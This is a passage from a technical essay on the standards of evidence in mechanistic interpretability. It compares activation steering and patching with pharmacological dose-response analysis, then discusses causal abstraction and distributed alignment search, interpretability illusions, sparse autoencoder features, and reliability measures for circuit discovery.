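Pinto also steered a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, towards refusing more often, but excluded that pair of curves. The excluded curves show how a fit can go wrong. In the agent setting, the measured effect rose to 0.995 at strength 30, where only 23% of the answers were still coherent, and then fell to −0.005 at strength 43, where only 1% were. The fitted curve sloped downwards to follow the fall, and its midpoint of 37.114 lay between two tested strengths. Compared with the chat midpoint of 16.695, this looked like a shift of +20.419, whereas finding where the responses crossed the halfway level gave a shift of −3.556.

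Pinto had decided in advance to reject any curve whose midpoint was above the strength at which steering no longer separates the two settings better than random directions do. This screen caught the problem, and Pinto excluded these curves even though they showed the largest upward shift in the study. Curves from another steering test on the same model passed the screen, and Pinto kept them. Experimenters can make such errors easier to spot by plotting coherence at every dose, much as drug trials record toxicity alongside benefit.

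Several of Pinto's predictions failed. Before testing Gemma-3-12B, Pinto used measurements of its internal response to the direction to predict that the model's midpoint would rise, and by more than any other model's after normalisation, but it fell by 38%. The predictor had ranked the first four models perfectly, and then the first five, which shows that a perfect correlation means little with so few cases. Pinto also expected that the single-dose ratio could not be computed for some models, as in an earlier study. With better-spaced strengths it could be computed for all of them, so the earlier failures resulted from the chosen doses. Third, Pinto predicted that one measured ratio would be compatible with no potency shift in all three cases that allowed the test, but this held in only two.

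### Drugs that work without their target

A regular dose–response curve shows that an intervention has an effect, but not how. About 97% of the uses for which companies test cancer drugs in clinical trials never gain US approval. Starting from that figure, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019) asked in *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs* whether some of these drugs act on the proteins their developers believe they target. A later review, *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?*, reports that they tested ten drugs aimed at six proteins, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable the genes for those proteins.

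If a drug kills cancer cells by blocking a protein, it should have little effect on cells that lack the protein. But Lin and colleagues found that one drug candidate killed such cells anyway, and they found similar problems with several others. They also showed that one drug actually acts on a different protein, CDK11. Testing more doses would not have exposed the error, because a drug that acts through the wrong protein also has a larger effect at higher doses.

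The equivalent test for steering is to remove the proposed target and steer again. Suppose steering along a direction raises a model's refusal rate from 20% to 80%, and a researcher claims it works through one group of heads. The unsteered model still refuses 20% of requests when those heads are ablated. If steering now raises the rate only to 25%, most of the effect depends on those heads. If it still raises the rate to 78%, the effect can occur without them.

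The second result is less decisive than it would be for a drug, because later heads may compensate for the missing ones. The test also works only if the ablation leaves normal behaviour mostly intact, just as the cancer cells had to survive without the target protein before anyone could test the drug on them.

### Rules for a chemical probe

Biologists use small molecules called chemical probes to find out what a protein does, and an unreliable probe can lead to years of misleading papers. In 2015, Cheryl Arrowsmith and colleagues recommended that a probe act on its target at concentrations below 100 nanomolar in a test tube and about 1 micromolar in cells, and that it be at least 30 times as potent against the target as against related proteins. They also recommended testing a molecule with nearly the same structure that does not bind the target, and repeating the experiment with a second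 probe of unrelated structure.

Each rule has a counterpart for neural networks:

| Rule for a chemical probe | Steering control | Patching control |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the probe reaches its target | Measure how far activations move at the layer where the proposed target reads them; remove the target and steer again | Check that the proposed downstream heads respond to the patch |
| Show that it is selective | Measure unrelated behaviours at the same strengths | Score the patch on unrelated tasks |
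| Test an inactive look-alike | Steer with random directions of equal norm (length), and with a direction from shuffled labels | Patch from a prompt that differs in an irrelevant detail, such as "park" for "store" |
| Repeat with an unrelated probe | Derive a second direction from other prompts by another method | Use a different kind of contrast prompt |

Random directions are the most common of these controls, and they rule out the possibility that any change of that size would have the same effect. But they match the steering direction less closely than an inactive molecule matches its probe. The molecule differs in one small respect, while a random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions is nearly at right angles to almost everything the model uses. A stricter control is to take the prompts that produced the steering direction, shuffle the labels that mark which ones show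 the behaviour, recompute the direction and rescale it to the original length. This keeps the topics and wording of the prompts but breaks the link to the behaviour.

The code also has to apply the planned controls. Pinto tested at least five random directions for each pair of curves, but later found that the code had never applied one registered condition, which required steering to beat those random directions in chat. Applying it afterwards removed one pair of curves, which had not shown a clear shift.

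Researchers can easily appear to satisfy the rule about a second probe without using one that is independent of the first. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered models along directions for moral concerns such as care and fairness, then steered them again with features from sparse autoencoders. The features had the larger effect in 17 of 20 cases. But for each concern, the researchers had chosen the ten features most similar in direction to the original, so both probes could share the same flaw. Choosing features by the passages that activate them, regardless of their similarity to the first direction, would make the second probe more independent.

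### Selectivity and side effects

Pharmacologists distinguish two sources of side effects. The review *Addressing Challenges in Targeted Therapy for Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* describes on-target toxicity as harm caused by blocking the intended protein in healthy cells. For instance, drugs that block vascular endothelial growth factor tend to raise blood pressure. Off-target toxicity arises when a drug blocks some other protein, and it usually varies between drugs of the same class. Osimertinib can harm the heart, while gefitinib, which targets the same protein, does not show this effect.

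Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour changes others. They used 67 behaviours, including concision, thoroughness and refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the behaviours responded reliably to their own steering direction. For each of these, they found the widest range of strengths that left the text intact, then generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths within it. A separate language model scored each answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They calculated each side effect as the slope of score against strength, multiplied by the width of the range.

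Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, roughly a thirtieth as much. A direction can therefore pass the random-direction control easily and still be far from selective. A double dissociation, which compares two components on two tasks, would also miss most of these effects.

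Many of the side effects are related. In each model, a single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation, running from long, explanatory answers to short ones. A direction for thoroughness makes answers less concise, which resembles on-target toxicity because thorough answers are usually long. Answer length accounts for at most 19% of the measured side effects, and about half of the significant ones remain largely unchanged after the researchers remove the shared pattern. These remaining effects are better candidates for off-target effects.

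The comparison between osimertinib and gefitinib suggests a way to separate on-target from off-target side effects. A researcher could derive several directions for the same behaviour, using different prompts and methods. Side effects that all the directions share probably come from the behaviour itself, while those that only one direction has probably come from something else in that direction. The prompts must differ enough that they don't share a confound, since its effects would appear in every direction and look on-target.

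Similarity between directions is a poor substitute for measuring side effects. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two directions, explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative explained 23%. One reason is that similarity is symmetric and side effects are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a direction changes as it passes through the unsteered model's layers, which correctly predicted the sign of 68% to 78% of the side effects that their method flagged.

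### Straight lines and reversals

Ong and colleagues summarised each response by a slope, which makes sense only if the response is close to a straight line, and they report only minor departures from linearity. Yu and colleagues also found near-linear responses when they steered 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters along five moral directions and measured how the models rated items on a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and direction, a straight line accounted for at least 90% of the variation. However, they had chosen the layer for each model partly by how well it showed a dose–response relationship, so the close fit partly reflects that choice.

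*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) found no such regularity. Zolfaghari trained one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. The difference between the copies' average activations gave a direction, which Zolfaghari added to the copy trained on correct answers at strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. At a strength of 1, the added vector was as long as an average activation. If the direction controlled accuracy, the share of wrong answers should have risen steadily from −2 to 2, but it went up and down in all seven runs.

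With 60 answers at each strength, each share has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a difference between two shares has a standard error of about 9. The shares at −2 and 2 differed by 1.7 to 25 points, which Zolfaghari considers small relative to the noise, but Llama's 25-point difference is nearly three standard errors. Comparing only −2 and 2 can also hide a large change in between. In one run of Gemma-2-2B, the shares were 70%, 50%, 47%, 48% and 72%. The first and last differ by 1.7 points, but the highest and lowest differ by 25. Picking the extremes of five noisy values exaggerates the gap, but damage would also produce a U shape, since a large push in either direction can break the model.

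Samples of the output support that reading. At strengths of 1 or more in either direction, many of the answers Zolfaghari inspected were a word or short string repeated dozens of times. The scoring method compared each answer with a correct and an incorrect reference answer, and returned a result even for meaningless text.

The findings are compatible if the studies covered different parts of the same kind of curve. In the invented example with an EC50 of 5, the refusal rate is 33% at strength 4, 50% at strength 5 and 64% at strength 6, which is close to a straight line. Yu and colleagues report that general ability held up to a relative strength of 0.20, whereas Zolfaghari's smallest push was as large as the activation itself. The response is therefore likely to be linear at low doses, flatten at higher ones and reverse once the output breaks down. The maximum effect can't be estimated from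 the slope at low doses. A reversal after the output breaks down is not evidence that the direction is irrelevant, so Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion and suggests testing strengths between 0 and 1.

### Where pharmacology transfers poorly

A concentration of 1 micromolar means the same in every laboratory, but the meaning of a steering strength of 10 depends on the length of the direction, the layer and the usual size of the model's activations. Pinto used maximum strengths of between 13 and 77 for most models and 4,096 for Gemma-3-12B. The models' chat midpoints differed by a factor of up to 479. Dividing each midpoint by the typical size of the model's activations reduced this to 21.7, still above the limit of 10 that Pinto had set for treating the scales as comparable. Ratios within one model avoid this problem. From chat to agent use, the midpoint fell by 886 units in Gemma-3-12B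 and by 12 in Qwen2.5-7B, but in both models the agent midpoint was a little over 60% of the chat midpoint.

The 30-fold selectivity rule is also a ratio, so a researcher could in principle apply it within one model by comparing the midpoints for the target behaviour and a side effect. But the output may become incoherent long before the strength reaches 30 times the target midpoint. OLMo-2-7B had a chat midpoint of 16.695, and none of its 200 chat answers was coherent at strength 43, less than three times that midpoint.

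Once a drug has occupied all its receptors, adding more has no further effect through them. The residual stream has no such limit, and a large enough steering vector overwhelms everything else in it. If the stream has a size of 100 and the vector has a size of 1,000 and is at right angles to it, layer normalisation shrinks the original content to about a tenth of what it would be without the vector. The model then responds much the same way to every prompt. A plateau in the dose-response curve may therefore mean that the direction has reached its full effect on the behaviour, or that the prompt no longer affects the output. Patching avoids the most extreme values as long as λ stays between 0 and 1, but a mixture of two normal activations may still be one that the model never produces.

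Unlike drug doses, steering strengths can also be negative. The four-parameter formula applies only to positive doses, so researchers have to fit positive and negative strengths separately or use another curve.

Finally, Clark could derive the shape of his curve from how molecules bind, but steering a neural network involves no binding from which to derive one. Pharmacologists face a milder version of this problem, since Hill did not claim a physical meaning for his exponent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues have derived an S-shaped response to steering mathematically, but only for a simplified model. When Pinto compared five curve shapes on five pairs of real curves, the four-parameter logistic fitted best for only one pair. The estimated shift in the midpoint varied by up to a factor of three depending on the shape, but its sign stayed the same in all 25 fits. For steering, the evidence therefore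 supports claims about which setting needs the larger dose better than claims about how much larger that dose is.

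## Testing what a feature or subspace represents

A dose–response curve or an ablation can show that a direction or head affects a behaviour, but not what that direction or head represents. Wang and colleagues claim that the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit carry the position of the repeated name. To test this, a researcher treats position as a variable, changes its value inside the model, and checks whether the output changes as it should if the heads carry position.

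### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction theory defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. In *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023), an alignment assigns each variable in the algorithm its own part of the network and translates that part's activations into values of the variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and translating the result always gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm. The alignment may ignore some neurons, merge several neurons into one variable, or map many activation values to one value of a variable, for example by counting every positive activation as "true".

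Interchange interventions test whether this holds. In the earlier example of a network that adds three digits, the hypothesis is that location L holds the sum of the first two. Suppose L in fact holds only the first digit, and the other two reach the output by another route. With 1 + 2 + 3 as the base and 4 + 5 + 6 as the source, the algorithm predicts 12, as before. But the swap moves only the 4, so the network outputs 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, which counts against the hypothesis. The next table adds three pairs.

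| Base | Source | Algorithm predicts | Network gives | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 12 | 9 | No |
| 1, 2, 3 | 5, 2, 7 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| 2, 4, 1 | 3, 0, 5 | 4 | 8 | No |
| 6, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 8 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

The IIA is 2/4, or 0.50, although the hypothesis is false. Both matches come from pairs with the same middle digit, where replacing the first digit has the same effect as replacing the sum. With random digits, about a tenth of pairs would share a middle digit, so the IIA would be about 0.10. If every pair shared its middle digit, the IIA would be 1.00. Researchers therefore need many pairs on which rival hypotheses predict different outputs.

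Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* points out that if the outputs matched on all the pairs, the network would not be using L to carry the third digit, even if L's activation correlated with that digit.

### Learning which subspace to swap

A low IIA may only reflect a poor alignment, since the part of the network that carries a variable need not be a set of neurons, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network that computes "a and b". Its inputs are 0 for false and 1 for true, and its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

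h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b

h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b

The network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing a should change the answer to "true". But swapping h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If the experimenter first rotates the hidden units back by 20 degrees, one axis holds a and the other holds b. Swapping along the first axis then gives a total of 1.88, so the answer becomes "true", as predicted.

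Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically. The experimenter chooses a layer and the number of dimensions the variable may occupy, and leaves the network's weights fixed. At each step, the procedure rotates the base and source activations, swaps the chosen dimensions, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation so that the output comes closer to the algorithm's prediction. An extension in *Interpretability at Scale* also learns how many dimensions to swap. With a single direction v of length 1, the swap is:

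patched activation = base activation + (source's projection on v − base's projection on v) × v

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. They asked whether the network first determines if each pair is equal. In the first layer, a search through groups of neurons reached an IIA of 0.60, while DAS reached 1.00. Both scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training data.

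Even an IIA of 1.00 can fail to establish what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues also studied a BERT language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly as if it held a true-or-false variable for whether one word implies the other, as "taxi" implies "car". They then searched inside that subspace for the identity of one of the words and found it with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The same search in the equality network gave an IIA of 0.51, close to chance, so that subspace did seem to hold the relation itself.

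### Waking a dormant pathway

DAS searches for any direction that produces the right output, even one the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how patching can create a signal that isn't present in the model's normal computation.

Suppose a layer has two activation values. The first is 3 when Mary comes first in the sentence and −3 when John does, but later layers don't use it, so it is causally disconnected. The second is always 0, but changing it would affect later layers, so it is dormant. The activations are therefore (3, 0) when Mary comes first and (−3, 0) when John does. Patching either value alone from one kind of sentence to the other has no effect, because later layers don't use the first value and the second is 0 in both.

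An experimenter could instead patch along the diagonal between the two axes, v = (0.71, 0.71). The base's projection on v is 2.12 and the source's is −2.12, so the patch adds −4.24 × v, or (−3, −3). The activation becomes (0, −3). The second value is never −3 on a normal sentence, and later layers respond to it. The diagonal correlates with word order because of the disconnected value, and patching along it changes the output because of the dormant one. An experimenter who saw only the output could conclude that the model stores word order along the diagonal.

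Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 Small. The position signal travels from the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 to the name movers in layers 9 and 10. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the layer 8 MLP in between, but DAS found a direction in this MLP that shifted the model's answer. The MLP has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden layer have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions and patched along the rest. They did the same for a direction in the residual stream after layer 8. The next table shows the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit.

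| Location | Whole activation patched | Learned direction | Direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, patching along the learned direction had a large effect, but patching the whole activation, which includes the component along that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. The residual stream is also a safer place to patch in principle, because everything earlier layers have written at the last token must pass through it, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP.

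The MLP result could also mean that the layer holds two copies of the position signal whose effects normally cancel, and that the patch changes only one. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because they expect similar directions in every MLP between two components that communicate. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Training cannot have produced that direction.

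### The reply from Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard the effects as facts about distributed representations and argue that the test for a disconnected part can also reject good directions.

Wu and colleagues take their example from a toy network in Makelov and colleagues' paper. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so its output equals x. The third value carries the signal, while the first is disconnected (it doesn't affect the output) and the second is dormant (it is 0 for every input). If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching the third value gives an output of 5, as it should. Patching along the diagonal of the first two changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1), which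 also gives an output of 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the third direction, patching along the remainder gave only 1.8, so the direction that carries the signal seemed to fail.

This calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1, which weakens the patch. Restoring its length, as Makelov and colleagues do, gives (0, 0.89, 0.45). Patching along this direction changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the good direction passes. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' statement that restoring the length would make the loss larger. The diagonal also passes, because only one direction in this hidden layer affects the output, and removing the disconnected part from either candidate leaves that direction. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the test is too strict.

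They also argue more generally that nothing prevents earlier layers from writing in directions that later layers ignore, so a real representation may have a disconnected part. Finding one is therefore weak evidence that a result is false. Comparison with patching the whole component gives stronger evidence, because it does not require splitting the direction.

Wu and colleagues also object to measuring the effect as a percentage fall in the logit difference, because a large percentage fall can be trivial. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves and the answer stays the same. The MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of sentences, which they count as a failure to find anything. But the average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6, which is not trivial. Makelov and colleagues add that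 three such components together would change the answer.

A strict accuracy score such as IIA can also miss real contributions. Wu and colleagues got an IIA of 0% when they searched for the correct name in the output of head 9.9 alone, and they needed up to 11 of the layer's 12 heads to get close to the best score available there. But Wang and colleagues found that this head directly affects the name's logit. An IIA of zero means that swapping the signal in one head does not change the answer, but the head may still carry some of that signal.

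Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is more damaging. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to make a model give one landmark's location for another, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower, and learned a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may fit only its own pair, and that it matches a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer. This objection does not apply to the IOI experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names, objects, places and templates.

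Much of the remaining disagreement is about which claim is being tested. The results support the claim that intervening in the layer 8 MLP can change how the model treats the two names, but they are evidence against the model normally carrying the position signal there.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

DAS rotates the activations, which is a linear operation, but causal abstraction does not require linearity. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version of DAS that replaces the rotation with a learnable invertible function. The test loses its meaning if this function is unrestricted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One is input-injectivity, which means roughly that different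 inputs always produce different activations in a layer. Another is output-surjectivity, which means that for every possible output, the layer has some activation that leads to it.

The addition task roughly illustrates why. An unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. It can convert the activation for the input 4, 5, 6 into "the first two digits sum to 9", whether or not the network ever computed that sum. After the swap, the sum is 9 and the third digit is 3, and the map can return any activation that makes the network output 12. The map has then done the addition, and the network has supplied only a distinct activation for each input and a way to produce each answer.

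Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in practice. With non-linear maps, randomly initialised language models reached an IIA of 100% on the IOI task, although they cannot do the task. The smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do it either, could also be matched to the algorithm. In the equality task, non-linear maps gave untrained networks an IIA above 80%. The original DAS results, which used rotations, had an IIA of up to 1.00 in the first layer but never above 0.67 in the second or 0.53 in the third. This difference seemed to show where the network computed the two equalities, but with non-linear maps the first layer was no longer easier to match.

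One response is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues agree that their result does not apply to these, but the test then assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly, and there is growing evidence that some concepts are encoded in other ways. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues argue against building linearity into the theory. They would treat each way of dividing up the activations as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. Linear maps can also mislead. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that DAS could not raise the IIA above chance in small untrained networks, but could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

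Another response is to require that the map work on new cases. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers must test DAS, like any trained model, on examples it has not seen. In earlier work on Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions, they report an IIA of around 85% even on inputs of a different kind from those used to find the alignment. This argument predates the proof by Sutter and colleagues and answers it only in part, because testing on new inputs would rule out a lookup table but not a flexible map that had learned to add.

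Comparing trained and untrained networks deals with that case more directly. Suppose a rotation scores 0.95 on the trained network and 0.50 on an untrained one, while a non-linear map scores 1.00 on both. The non-linear map's score is not evidence of what the network learned, because the map scores just as well without training. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for perfect IIA became simpler as training progressed, so it is also useful to report the simplest kind of map that reaches a given score. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

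### Features that change with the dictionary

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid one of these problems because they learn features without being given an algorithm to match, which has made their features attractive as basic units. If every SAE trained on a model found the same complete list of indivisible features, a researcher could look up what each one represents.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give two reasons to doubt that such a list exists. First, they combined features from SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching, and found that smaller SAEs are incomplete. Second, they trained SAEs, called meta-SAEs, on the directions that another SAE had learned, and found that features from the larger SAE were often combinations of features from a smaller one. For example, a feature for Paris might break down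 into features for France, capital cities and place names.

The claim "the model has a feature for Paris" is therefore incomplete without the size of the SAE. The model may represent a concept that has no feature in a particular SAE, and it may not represent a concept as a single unit even when the SAE has a feature for it. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for better units or choosing the SAE size that suits the task. A feature can still be useful for predicting or changing behaviour, and a claim limited to that use can hold even if the feature is not a basic unit.

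### Removing a concept and nothing else

If several features share a concept, ablating one may leave most of the concept in place, while ablating all of them may remove other information too. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures this trade-off for interventions based on probes, and researchers could apply the same measures to SAE features. Completeness is how fully the intervention changes the target property. Selectivity is how little it changes other properties. The paper combines them in a harmonic mean:

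reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Reliability here is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which penalises a low score on either measure. An intervention that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0, so its ordinary average would be 0.5, but its harmonic mean is 0. In measurement theory, reliability instead concerns whether a result repeats.

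*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) calculates selectivity from a probe for a property that the intervention should leave alone:

selectivity = 1 − change in the probe's probabilities / largest possible change

Suppose an experimenter removes information about tense, then checks a probe that predicts whether the subject is singular. The probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 before the intervention and 0.7 after. The change is 0.2 and the largest possible change is 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.78. If completeness is 0.95, the combined score is 0.86.

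Stronger interventions tend to be more complete but less selective. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that if an intervention also damages other representations, the experimenter cannot tell whether the behaviour changed because the target property was gone. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* compares four methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Its own method had perfect completeness and the best combined score on every set of tests but one, where another method was more selective. These scores cover only the properties that the experimenter thought to probe. They also depend on the probes, which may detect information that the model does not use or miss information that it does.

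### A definition based on each step

IIA compares final outputs, so it does not check directly whether the network's internal values match the algorithm's. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) makes this criticism and proposes axioms that a valid interpretation should satisfy, each with an allowed error, ε. Some require equivalence, meaning that the interpretation agrees with the network over the whole sequence of steps up to any point, and that each step introduces little error of its own. Others require replaceability, meaning roughly that the interpretation's version of the early steps can replace the network's without changing the result much.

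The axioms treat whole sequences and single steps separately because small errors can add up. The proposed algorithm for IOI has three steps. If each step were wrong on a different 5% of sentences, the whole sequence would be wrong on 15%. An interpretation could then stay within a 5% error limit at every step but exceed it overall.

Checking internal values gives more evidence than checking outputs alone, but it would not by itself expose a dormant pathway. In the two-value example, the projection on the diagonal is 2.12 when Mary comes first and −2.12 when John does, so the value read from it would be correct on every sentence. The paper describes its axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

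### Controls for a claim about representation

The direction in the residual stream after layer 8 has passed more of these checks than most. The claim is that it carries the position of the repeated name, and Makelov and colleagues report the following results:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Test on new names, objects, places and templates | The patch changes the answer on 74.8% of sentences |
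| Patch the whole activation | Similar effect: 123.6%, against 140.7% for the direction |
| Remove the part that the name movers do not read | Similar effect: 127.5% |
| Find the direction by another method | Cosine similarity of 0.78 with a direction calculated from the name movers' attention; about 0.03 for random directions |
| Identify what writes to it | The S-inhibition heads do |

The third control is less exact here than in an MLP because every part of the residual stream feeds into at least one later component. Makelov and colleagues therefore removed only the part that the three name mover heads do not read, though other heads may use it.

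The fourth and fifth controls connect the direction to components that researchers had identified without DAS. A method that optimises only the final output cannot establish this connection, and a direction that works by activating a dormant pathway is unlikely to have it. In the layer 8 MLP, for example, the disconnected part of the learned direction separated the two word orders much better than the part that affected the output.

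Other controls depend on how the researcher found the representation. If the researcher learned the map through a search, running the same search on an untrained network shows how much of the score the map can produce by itself. If the feature came from an SAE, the researcher can repeat the test with SAEs of other sizes and ablate related features together. Any claim that a subspace encodes a relation or an abstract property also requires searching the subspace for simpler variables from which later layers could compute that property, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues did with BERT. For the position direction, this could mean patching between sentences with different names in the same order, which should not change the model's answer if the direction encodes only position.

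## Reliability, agreement between methods and calibration: standards from measurement theory

Each experiment described so far produces a number or a list of components, such as a faithfulness of 87% or a circuit of 26 heads. If another researcher ran the same search on new sentences from the same templates and found a very different list, the first list would be poor evidence about GPT-2 Small. Psychologists have long had this problem with test scores, so before they interpret a score, they check whether it repeats and whether other tests of the same trait give consistent results. Scientists also calibrate instruments on cases where they already know the correct reading.

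### True scores and error

Classical test theory treats every score as a sum:

observed score = true score + error

A person's true score is the average they would get if they could take the test many times without remembering it. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

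If true scores have a variance of 60 and errors a variance of 40, the reliability is 0.6.

Nobody can observe true scores, so researchers estimate reliability by measuring twice. For example, an experimenter could randomly split 100 prompts in half, compute the importance of each attention head on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. If the correlation is 0.6, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an estimated reliability of 2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75 for scores from all 100 prompts. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.9 would require 300 prompts.

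A network with fixed weights gives the same answer each time it runs the same prompts, so to measure reliability the experimenter has to decide what to vary. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, separates error by source. For a circuit, the sources might include the prompts, the templates and the random starting point of the search for the circuit. Adding prompts from the same templates reduces only the error from the choice of prompts.

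A measurement can also repeat perfectly and still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy.

### How noise hides agreement

Random error lowers the correlation between two measures. Charles Spearman published a formula for this effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose two methods score the importance of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. Even if the methods would agree perfectly without noise, their scores should correlate at only about 0.65, the square root of 0.6 × 0.7. An observed correlation of 0.50 would then imply a true correlation of 0.50 / 0.65 = 0.77, so much of the apparent disagreement would be noise. If both reliabilities were 0.95, the same observed correlation would imply a true correlation of only 0.53, so most of the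 disagreement would be real.

The formula assumes that the two methods' errors are unrelated. When they share errors, the observed correlation can exceed this ceiling.

### How much a circuit changes when the prompts change

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how well automatic circuit searches repeat. Exact patching is too slow for most such searches. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, so with two runs per edge and prompt, 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates each effect from a gradient, which is the slope of the outcome with respect to an activation:

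estimated effect = change in activation × slope

If patching changes an activation by 3 and the slope is 0.4, the estimated effect is 1.2. This estimate is inaccurate when the slope changes between the clean and contrast values, so a variant called EAP-IG (IG stands for "integrated gradients") averages the slope at several points between them.

Méloux and colleagues first computed exact effects in GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. An edge may matter more on some sentences than on others, so this variation is not measurement error. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, because the approximation adds noise.

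Averaging over many prompts reduces both kinds of variation, but a circuit search then keeps or drops each edge depending on whether its average effect is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.100, an edge that averages 0.102 with a standard error of 0.005 would pass in about two-thirds of repeated samples, while an edge that averages 0.150 would almost always pass. Small fluctuations can therefore change which edges are in the circuit, even when the most important ones stay.

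To measure these changes, Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap datasets for each model and task. They drew each dataset's prompts at random from the original set with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They ran the whole EAP-IG search on each dataset and compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 16 have an index of 16/24, or 0.67. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The tasks included IOI and "greater-than", in which the model has to supply a year later than one in the prompt.

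| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

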